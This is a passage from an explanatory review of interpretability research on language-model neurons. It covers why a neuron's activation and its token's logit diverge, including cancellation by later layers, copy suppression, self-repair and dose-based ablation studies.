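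As expected, the changes in the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes did. But they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random changes. They replaced the top token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

The two results are compatible because most tokens have almost no probability. Every token contributes equally to the overall movement of the logits, but the prediction depends mainly on the few plausible ones. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the" could continue with "cup" or "glass". If each has half the probability, raising one logit slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction. Making the same change to the logits of two implausible tokens has practically no effect.

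The weak directions contain much of the difference between plausible tokens. Xu measured how much of the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors lies in these directions. The share was 7 to 11 times as large for two frequent tokens as for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. For the model's two leading candidates, it was 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as for two frequent tokens. Most of the effect therefore comes from something frequent tokens have in common, and a smaller part is specific to the context.

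A neuron can thus have tiny congruences and still influence a close choice between two tokens. Suppose its congruence is 0.1 with " an" and −0.1 with " a", its activation is 10 and the scale is 4. It adds 0.25 to the logit of " an" and subtracts 0.25 from that of " a", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.65. Miller and Neo's search for highly congruent neurons would miss it. The test for entropy neurons could also mislabel it, because the test measures how much a neuron's effect varies over the whole vocabulary, and two tokens barely change that measurement.

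The term "null space" therefore seems to fit some models better than others. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen or so directions have almost no amplification, and a neuron writing there can do little except change the scale. In the Pythia and Llama models Xu studied, amplification declines smoothly, and even the weakest 5% of directions retain a fair amount. The two Qwen models have a few directions with nearly zero amplification. When Xu excluded these, the effect of the remaining weak directions roughly doubled relative to random changes, which indicates that the weak directions matter more than the empty ones.

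Xu reports, citing measurements by Stolfo and colleagues, that the scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B but only about 40% in Pythia. The rest could include a substantial direct effect. Its size for any one neuron is less clear, because Xu changed everything in the weak directions at once. The extra harm was also concentrated in relatively few texts. In the typical document, changing the weak directions increased the loss no more than changing random ones.

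### Helping a later component choose "a" or "an"

A neuron can also promote a token through later components. Suppose its output weights are perpendicular to the unembedding vector of " an", so its direct effect on that token's logit is zero, but they line up with the input weights of a later neuron that promotes " an". If the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation by 2, and the later neuron has a congruence of 3 with " an" at a scale of 4, then the earlier neuron's total effect is to raise the logit of " an" by 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5.

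To choose correctly between " a" and " an", a model has to anticipate a word it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* by giving Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". All the models they studied usually got " a" right, but only the one with 14 billion parameters reliably produced " an" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose " a".

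Hanna and Ameisen studied features instead of neurons. The features came from transcoders, separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using units that are rarely active and easier to interpret. Like a neuron, each feature has an activation and a fixed output vector. At the word "is", the models had active features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", and these fed into other features that promote the article.

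Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun features affect the article by setting them to zero in prompts the model had answered correctly and multiplying them by five in prompts it had got wrong. Removing them made " an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting random features didn't help. Where the correct article was " a", neither change had much effect, probably because " a" is the model's default.

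Most of the noun features' influence on " an" must normally pass through later features. The alternative is that the noun features are congruent with " an", and that their direct effect, together with a general signal that an article is due, explains the result. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, so that later features could not respond. Removing the noun features then did less damage, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

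Competition between tokens might explain why boosting the noun features sometimes lowered the article's probability. Many of these features promote the noun itself. With the later features frozen, boosting the noun features could raise the logit of "accountant" without raising that of " an", which would reduce the probability of " an". Freezing every other feature also can't show which of them matters. Hanna and Ameisen's circuit diagrams suggest that the ones that promote articles do, but freezing only those would be a stricter test.

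The noun features carry only a small part of the total influence on the prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest comes from features that detect the need for an article and promote both forms. Such features match the case in the table where the logits of both articles rise by 1 and " an" gains less than two percentage points. A feature like this could add a lot to the logit of " an" whenever an article is needed without helping the model choose " an" over " a".

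To choose between "a" and "an", the model needs to know how the next word sounds, since English has "an hour" but "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for this information in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained a classifier on word embeddings to distinguish words that follow "a" from words that follow "an", using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". They then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 correctly in the Llama model, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. After they removed the single direction the classifier had found, a new classifier did no better than chance.

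To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee created 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words. They varied only the part along the sound direction and put each embedding in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate into English. As that part moved from the typical value for consonants to the typical value for vowels, the models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". Since these words were invented, the models can't have memorised which article goes with them.

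Kim and Lee next tested whether the model already represents a specific upcoming word when it predicts the article. They trained a linear map that takes the model's state just before the article and predicts its final state one position later. In late layers, the map's five most likely tokens included the actual next word about 90% of the time. The map was much less accurate at randomly chosen positions. Both results come from cases where the model's top prediction was correct for both tokens, so they probably overstate how well the model's states predict upcoming words in general.

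They then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier state that corresponds to the sound of the coming word. At the most effective layer, setting the state's value along that direction to the average for the other article flipped 84% to 90% of the models' choices. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it flipped 80% of choices from "a" to "an" and 92% from "an" to "a".

This last experiment has a weakness, because the map could have learned to predict the next sound from the choice of article itself. A state that is about to produce "an" will nearly always lead to a word beginning with a vowel sound. Reversing the map would then recover a direction that promotes one article over the other, and moving along that direction would be expected to flip the choice. The invented words avoid this problem because Kim and Lee changed only the word and left the state before the article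 alone. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the exact computation.

The two studies suggest that the model predicts a likely noun, uses its sound to choose the article, and passes the result to components that promote that article. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large could be one of those components, since it is in a late layer and reads information that builds up over many earlier layers. Neither study examined GPT-2, so this is a guess. If it's right, neurons that help the model predict "apple" also help it predict " an", but their activations would coincide with " an" only in sentences about apples.

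## Do later layers cancel what the neuron wrote?

Miller and Neo's last explanation was that later layers might cancel the neuron's effect by adding something close to the negative of its output to the residual stream. The token's logit would then rise by less than the neuron's direct effect, and the model might predict another token even though the neuron is highly active. This can happen in an ordinary run, with no ablation.

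Only later components can cancel a neuron's output. For the " an" neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, that leaves layers 32 to 35.

### A component that reads the neuron's output

As before, let u be the neuron's own contribution to the token's logit. Suppose a later component reads the neuron's output and takes back a share k of that contribution. If R₀ is the part of the logit that doesn't respond to the neuron, then

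logit = u − ku + R₀ = (1 − k)u + R₀

and if u and R₀ vary independently,

correlation = (1 − k) × SD u ÷ √((1 − k)² Var u + Var R₀)

The table uses the same spreads as the earlier example, an SD of 1 for u and 2 for R₀.

| Share taken back (k) | Rise in the logit when u rises by 1 | Correlation of activation with logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.24 |

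Direct logit attribution credits the neuron with the whole of u in every row, because it counts the later component's response separately.

The correlation falls here only because R₀ varies too. If R₀ were constant, the correlation would be 1 for any k below 1, since a component that always cancels half of the neuron's effect is equivalent to halving the neuron's congruence. Cancellation that depends on the context lowers the correlation more. Suppose u has a mean of 2 and an SD of 1 where the neuron fires, and a later head cancels all of it in a random half of those places and none of it in the other half. The head still removes half on average, but the correlation is now 0.41, even if nothing else varies.

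### Neurons that suppress likely words

In all five of their GPT-2 Medium models, Gurnee and colleagues found a sudden shift at the very end of the network from prediction neurons to suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a group of related tokens. They found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Sharing one table for embedding and unembedding can't be the reason for the shift, because GPT-2 does this and Pythia doesn't.

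Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress, such as years. Suppose that wherever a year is likely, a prediction neuron adds 3 to the logit of "1970" and a suppression neuron subtracts 1, and that both are inactive everywhere else. The logit is then 2 higher where a year is likely than elsewhere. The suppression neuron's activation therefore correlates positively with the logit of "1970", even though the neuron lowers that logit.

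Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a token from their group is plausible but not certain. Their evidence doesn't show that the suppression neurons read what the prediction neurons wrote. Both kinds might instead respond to the same earlier cue. Then k would be zero even though their contributions partly offset each other.

The weights of newer models contain more direct signs of cancellation. In twelve models with gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each neuron reads through its linear input weights (w_in) with the direction it writes. The " an" neuron writes roughly what it reads and so amplifies it. Other neurons, which they call depletion neurons, write the opposite of what they read and so reduce it. In all twelve models, the typical neuron leaned towards amplifying in the early-middle layers and towards depletion in the last layers.

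Some depletion neurons act only in contexts that their gate detects. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron that reads and writes along the direction for "review" and whose gate detects that a verb should come next. The neuron removes some of the support for "review" where a verb is likely and does almost nothing where the gate value is near zero. This would make cancellation depend on context. But weights alone don't show how often such neurons fire or how much they remove.

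### Heads that suppress repeated words

The best-understood case of suppression is an attention head, number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe what it does in the sentence "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war":

1. Earlier components predict " love", a word that is already in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends to the earlier " love".
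3. The head writes against " love", which lowers its logit and leaves more probability for " war".

This is cancellation in the strict sense, because the head responds to a prediction that earlier components wrote. McDougall and colleagues checked each step in the weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to a token when given that token's unembedding vector as the current prediction. For 84.7%, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

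They then measured how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this explains. They replaced most of the head's output with averages and kept only the part that lowers the scores of tokens the model was already predicting. The model's predictions moved 76.9% less than when they replaced the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of what the head does. Copy suppression doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. The head's attention also depends on information in the stream other than the predicted token's unembedding vector.

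For a neuron that promotes " love", the effect of a given activation would depend on the earlier text. If the neuron adds 2 to the logit of " love" and the word hasn't occurred, this head has no earlier " love" to attend to, and the 2 remains. If the word has occurred, the head might subtract 1.5. The head also suppresses tokens related to an earlier word, such as " prison" after " prisons", so the exact token doesn't have to be in the text.

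Copy suppression doesn't always stop the model from predicting the suppressed word, which may be the correct one. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, the correct next word is " John". The head makes " John" less likely, but not by enough to change the prediction. The head reduced the loss on average, but it hurt almost as many predictions as it helped.

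Function words, including "an", are among the tokens this head suppresses least. McDougall and colleagues point out that seeing a function word once doesn't make it more likely to appear again, so there is little mistaken copying to correct. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models. If the heads in GPT-2 Large also suppress function words only weakly, copy suppression is unlikely to be what cancels the " an" neuron's output.

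### Attribution to output that is no longer there

The head in GPT-2 Small lowers a token whichever component raised it. In other cases, later components remove the output of one particular component, and this can make direct logit attribution misleading. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a small transformer with four layers. They tracked how much of each component's output was still present at later points in the stream:

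projection ratio = (stream · output) ÷ (output · output)

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that none of it remains along its own direction. For one head in layer 0, the ratio stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 partly cancelled the layer 0 head's output, and together they typically removed 90.7% of it.

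Janiak and colleagues checked that these heads were responding to the first head by subtracting the first head's output from the information the later heads could pass on. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on reading what the first head wrote.

Attribution counts the first head's full contribution, even when later heads erase part of it. Janiak and colleagues applied attribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. The first head's contribution correlated at −0.70 with that of the heads that erase it, and on average the erasing heads removed 61% of what the first head appeared to add.

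In one prompt used by Janiak and colleagues, something is in the cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model predicts " bottom". According to attribution, the first head favours " bottom" over " top". The researchers then gave this head input from 300 unrelated texts, but still calculated the attribution on the original prompt. The head's apparent contribution hardly changed, so it can't have been using the sentence to choose " bottom". The contributions of four other heads with large attributions changed greatly in the same test.

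The same mistake is possible with a neuron. Suppose attribution credits the neuron with adding 2 to a word's logit, and later heads subtract 1.8 only because the neuron wrote its output. The contributions of all components still add up to the correct logit, but the neuron's net effect on it is 0.2. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so we don't yet know how often this happens with neurons in larger models.

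Some neurons also remove information about the word the model has just read, rather than a prediction about the next one. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found early neurons in the OPT models that fire almost only on one word and its variants. One in the largest model detects "weather", promotes likely continuations such as " patterns" and " conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of such neurons suppress the words that activate them.

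### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for cancellation between whole layers rather than individual components. They added up everything each layer wrote at a position, calculated the cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers, and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens.

In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write in a direction partly opposite to that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length with a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. By comparison, two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would rarely have a similarity below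 −0.03.

Two layers could oppose each other only because both respond to something earlier, so Patrawala and colleagues also rescaled the first layer's output before it reached the second layer. The second layer's opposition grew almost linearly with that output, which shows that the second layer does respond to the first. Most of the opposition comes from MLP layers, which oppose both the previous MLP layer and the attention heads just before them. Attention layers tend to reinforce one another.

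On average, a neuron loses a fifth of its effect (−0.2), but the change depends on the direction in which it writes. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the second layer's response to small changes by a matrix and looked at the directions in which the first layer wrote most. The responses formed two clusters. In one, the second layer subtracted about as much as the first had added, so a neuron writing in those directions would have almost no lasting effect on the stream. In the other, the second layer added roughly half as much again, so a neuron would have about 1.5 times the effect its output weights suggest.

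This correction can't explain the imperfect match of the " an" neuron. GPT-2 lacks the correction, and models that have it show it most strongly in the first two thirds of their layers. In a 36-layer model those would be layers 0 to 23, well before layer 31. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the absence, since Microsoft's Phi models also use dropout after their attention and MLP parts and also lack the correction. Dropout randomly sets some outputs to zero during training, so perhaps a later layer can't learn to remove something that may not be there. A measure of whole layers could still miss a single component in layer 32 that cancels the " an" neuron, because the neuron is only one of thousands in its layer.

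Other work also places most of the erasing in the earlier layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds with the residual stream it adds to. After a few early layers, most layers in the first half of the model added outputs that pointed partly in the opposite direction to the stream. From around the middle, layers strengthened what was already there.

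That doesn't necessarily contradict the depletion neurons Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers, because the two measures differ. Gerstner and Schütze looked at weights and counted every neuron equally, however rarely it fires, while Csordás and colleagues measured the combined output on ten maths problems. A late layer can strengthen the stream overall while a few of its neurons lower the scores of particular tokens. Csordás and colleagues also acknowledge that the cosine doesn't show what a layer newly writes while erasing or strengthening something else.

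### How much of the opposition is about the token?

Cancellation seems much larger when the components' contributions to a logit are added up. In Oskin's eighteen models, the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit add up to a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, if the net is 10, some components lower the logit by 70 and others raise it by 80.

Most of this cancellation is probably not a response to the prediction. Any component's output has some dot product with the token's unembedding vector, and across thousands of components with other functions, about half of these products will be negative. Many contributions also barely change from text to text. The components' average outputs account for about half of both the positive and negative totals in GPT-2, and about three quarters in Oskin's main model. A constant contribution moves the logit by the same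 amount everywhere, so it doesn't affect the logit's correlation with a neuron's activation.

Oskin also tested whether models have circuits that suppress a particular competing token. The test used the pairs from the earlier comparison, a hundred per model, in which the last four tokens are the same but the predictions differ. Suppose the model predicts X at one position and Y at the other. X was a serious candidate at the second position, so a circuit for suppressing X should be active there. Oskin compared the push against X with the push against another token from the model's top fifty and against a random token.

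| Model | Negative ÷ positive contributions: losing token | Another candidate | Random token | Rise in logit without the 8 most negative components: losing token | Another candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

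Components opposed the losing token no more than the winning one, and this opposition was no more concentrated in a few components than it would be if the contributions had random signs. In at least 95% of pairs, the net contribution to the losing token's logit was still positive. The token lost because the components promoting the winner contributed more, typically by three to five logits.

In GPT-2, the sixteen components that added most to a token's logit where it was the top prediction still added 67% as much where it lost. Components that promote a word therefore often still raise its logit when another word wins. So when the " an" neuron is active and " an" loses, strong support for another word seems a more likely reason than cancellation by later layers.

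This can be true even though suppression neurons and copy-suppression heads exist, because neither has to target one particular candidate. A suppression neuron for years lowers the whole group whenever a year is plausible, including when a year is correct. It would then lower X at both of Oskin's positions, so it wouldn't stand out at the one where X lost. A copy-suppression head, which lowers any predicted word already in the text, could lower both the losing token and the other candidate, so comparing the two would hide its effect.

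The test could also miss a head that acts strongly in only a few cases, because Oskin reports medians over all pairs. Half of the benefit from the head in GPT-2 Small comes from 5% of predictions. Oskin also counts a head's channels separately, so removing the eight most negative components could leave most of a suppressing head in place.

Both Gurnee and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues give evidence that some components regularly lower the scores of likely words. Oskin gives evidence that this suppression doesn't normally decide between two candidates. These results don't conflict, because neither of the first two groups shows that suppression is usually the reason a word loses.

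### Why would a model cancel its own output?

One possible reason later layers cancel what a neuron wrote is that earlier components are overconfident. Suppose they give " love" a probability of 90% in contexts where it is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1, or about 0.98. Subtracting 1.8 from the logit of " love" lowers its probability to about 60% and the loss to 0.67. Lowering a word's logit can therefore improve the predictions even when that word is the most likely one.

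McDougall and colleagues found that the head they studied makes GPT-2 Small less certain and less overconfident, whereas most heads do the opposite. They caution that this may be a side effect. The head may have formed to correct early heads that copy words too readily, which would also reduce overconfidence. They considered a third explanation for models that use the same table for embedding and unembedding. In these models, the current token's embedding tends to predict the same token again, and the head may have formed to counter that. This wouldn't explain the weaker versions of the head in Pythia, which has separate tables.

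Erasure could also free space. The residual stream of the four-layer model has only 512 dimensions, shared by all its heads and neurons. Once later components have used the first head's output, removing it makes room for something else. This fits the slow erasure in that model, where the output survived for a whole layer, better than the correction between neighbouring layers. As Patrawala and colleagues point out, any later layer could free the space, so it is odd that the next one does most of the erasing.

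Patrawala and colleagues propose instead that one layer writes several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might use the rest of the number to keep only "million". This would explain why the correction is selective. It also fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B makes corrections more often later in a text, and more often for numbers, dates and punctuation, which depend more on context. They did not test the idea directly.

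They also considered a simpler cause. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, which carries no information about the original's size, so a layer might write too much and the next layer might correct the excess. But that should shrink everything the layer wrote, not only some directions. The cancellation also persists in Gemma 2, which normalises the layers' outputs as well as their inputs, and in OLMo 2, which normalises the outputs instead.

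Of these reasons, calibration seems the most plausible for the " an" neuron. Only four layers remain after it, so freeing space would be of little use, and GPT-2 lacks the correction between neighbouring layers. Suppression neurons in layers 32 to 35 could lower " an" where it is plausible but uncertain, although the studies of suppression covered smaller GPT-2 models. In Miller and Neo's graph, " an" is almost always the top prediction at activations of about 10, so whatever later layers subtract there is too little to make another word the top prediction. Cancellation could therefore account for false alarms only at lower activations, where the curve is noisy.

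## Why does removing a neuron often change so little?

A direct way to check whether a neuron matters to its word is to remove the neuron and measure how far the word's logit falls. The drop is often much smaller than the neuron's direct effect. One reason is self-repair, in which later components change their output after the neuron is removed and offset part of the drop.

Self-repair is a difference between two runs, one with the neuron and one without it. It is easy to confuse with cancellation, which happens within a single ordinary run. Nothing is removed in ordinary runs, so self-repair can't lower a correlation measured in them and isn't a fifth explanation for Miller and Neo's mismatch.

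When a neuron is removed, other components can compensate for it, which misleads anyone who uses ablation to find out what a correlation means. Suppose a neuron's activation closely follows the logit of a word, and the neuron adds 1.5 to that logit in every ordinary run. If other components add 1.2 more than usual once the neuron is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. Someone who saw only that small drop would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the neuron merely accompanies the prediction.

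### Small effects without self-repair

Sometimes removing a neuron does little damage for the rest of the model to repair. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model with 250,880 neurons, ablating one neuron had a median effect of 0.000024 on the model's average loss over its written reasoning. A sham change the size of a rounding error had an effect of about 0.0001, so the typical neuron's effect was too small to measure. The paper attributes the small size partly to neurons whose effects cancel one another.

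Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides the effect of neurons that matter for only a few tokens. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.05 at one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.00005, which is also below that threshold.

The softmax can also hide a neuron's effect. If a token's log-odds against all other tokens combined are 6, its probability is 99.8%. Removing a neuron that contributes 1.5 to those log-odds lowers the probability only to 98.9%, even if no other component compensates, because the remaining contributions still add up to 4.5.

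The six redundant neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word after "an" could be an example. Shilov and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. After they removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers as these six, the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever of the six they removed, even one in layer 14 that had a strong effect when it was the only one left. By contrast, removing one neuron from a group that copies words from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

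These tests show that only some neurons are replaceable. They don't show whether the remaining neurons changed their output. To detect self-repair, researchers have to measure the other components before and after the removal.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the model should answer "baseball". For each layer, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

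For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they use. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 added much more to the top token's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had lowered that logit in the ordinary run, lowered it less after the ablation.

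Self-repair must be able to arise without dropout, because this model was trained without it. Dropout would otherwise have been a natural explanation, since it pushes a model to develop substitutes for missing parts.

### Partial and noisy repair

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text from The Pile, using up to a million tokens per model. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

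self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to how the logit changed after removal. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

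One mechanism they found involves no later head or neuron at all. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. The attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer run side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads. As in Oskin's removals, taking out a head usually shrinks the residual stream and therefore the scale. With S for the scale before the ablation and S′ for the scale after it,

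change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where the logits are first shifted so that their average is zero.

Suppose the token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. With the scale held fixed, it would have changed by −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

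This repair is largely an artefact of looking at one logit. If the strongest rival has a logit of 13 and the head doesn't affect it directly, the change of scale raises that logit to 13.26. The token's lead then falls from 2 to 1.53, a drop of nearly the full 0.5, so the change of scale does almost nothing to protect the prediction.

When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output from other text, the normalisation scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens. When they replaced it with zero, the scale shrank on all of them. Across many layers and models, they estimated that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough, because dividing by a small direct effect can give extreme values, and they had to cap the ratio between 0 and 100%.

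Neurons in later MLP layers also contributed. Suppose a neuron subtracts 0.7 from a logit for every 1 that a head adds. Removing the head takes away the 1, but the neuron also stops subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In over 40% of the cases they examined, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

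Different neurons did this in different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be suppression neurons, each responding to its own group of words. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some in each direction, and largely offset one another, so the few helpful neurons were only part of the change in the layer.

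These studies removed heads or layers, but the components removed in Oskin's test included neurons. The logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the predicted amount, and Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components. However, the figures come from one model and use the token's own logit, so they may include some of the normalisation effect. In GPT-2, the same calculation gave a negative percentage, which makes no sense as a measure of damage. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, although its direction agrees with the other studies.

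### Changing a neuron by degrees

An ablation compares only two states, with the component and without it. Suppose a later neuron contributes −0.8 to a prediction before the ablation and −0.4 after it. These two measurements can't show whether the neuron responds in proportion to the removed signal or only when that signal falls below some level.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal in steps instead. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in only one detail. They measured the verdict as the difference between the average logits of words such as "true" and words such as "false".

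Llama-3-8B had one neuron that carried the verdict, in layer 18, and Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had two each. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement reduced the gap, summed over both statements, by 52.7% to 56.6%. That is a large effect for one or two neurons, but the swap reverses their signal, which is a bigger change than removing it. If the gap responds roughly in proportion, removing the signal would reduce the gap by only about a quarter.

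Ahmad and colleagues describe every such change as a dose. For a pair of statements, let m be the midpoint between the neuron's two activations and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Setting the activation to v gives

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it.

Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 3 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × 3 ÷ (−4) = −1.5, which is more than a full reversal. If the activations in another pair are 4 and 3, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −7. An experimenter who sets the neuron to zero in both cases unintentionally makes very different changes to the verdict signal.

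Using the average activation doesn't entirely solve this. The dose averages near 0 if true and false statements are equally common, but it can be large when a pair's two activations are close together. The largest in the study was 5.1 in absolute value. Substituting an activation from a randomly chosen statement is even less predictable, because a statement of the same kind changes almost nothing, while one of the opposite kind reverses the signal. This could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, though Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it on ordinary text.

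### Does repair come from opposition that was already there?

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. They chose parts whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Most were neurons, and the others were attention channels or combinations of neurons or channels. At each dose, they replaced one part's activation with its value on the partner statement and measured how much of the correct verdict disappeared. This amount is the part's contribution, E, which is positive if the part supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it.

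They found that, for doses between −1 and +1,

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the part contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the verdict neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call the part a counterweight if γ is negative, because it then pushes against the verdict neurons' signal, and a relay if γ is positive, because it then passes the signal on.

The table gives the fitted contributions of two counterweights in Mistral-7B. The line fits the neuron closely and the attention component only roughly.

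| Dose to the verdict neurons | Neuron 8773, layer 31 (own = −0.39, γ = −0.40) | Attention component, layer 22 (own = +0.30, γ = −0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (ordinary run) | −0.79 | +0.22 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.39 | +0.30 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | About 0 | +0.39 |

The neuron opposes the verdict in the ordinary run and opposes it less when the signal is removed. Moving the signal from +1 to 0 therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. In an ablation experiment this increase looks like repair, although the neuron doesn't support the verdict at any of these doses.

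Of the 81 parts that the verdict neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in ordinary runs. A component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would show a flat line followed by a rise, but the responses didn't look like that.

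The lines were fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested by predicting the contributions at +½ and −½. They explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth and roughly straight, but a curve with one extra term predicted the same points better. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer fitted it.

The weights give some independent support. Parts whose input weights aligned more closely with the verdict neurons' output weights tended to have a larger γ in absolute value, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment didn't show whether a part would be a counterweight or a relay.

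Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweights. Two differences between the experiments probably explain why this is so far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. First, Ahmad and colleagues swapped an activation for one from a partner statement, which needn't shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does. They say their figure doesn't apply to deletions. Second, they measured a gap between logits, and as the earlier example showed, a change of scale affects a gap much less than it affects a single large logit.

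Their evidence about the counterweights is strong, but it covers only one task and one position in the text. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays also depends on how they chose the candidates, so it doesn't show that counterweights are three times as common as relays in general. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that becomes active only after an ablation.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

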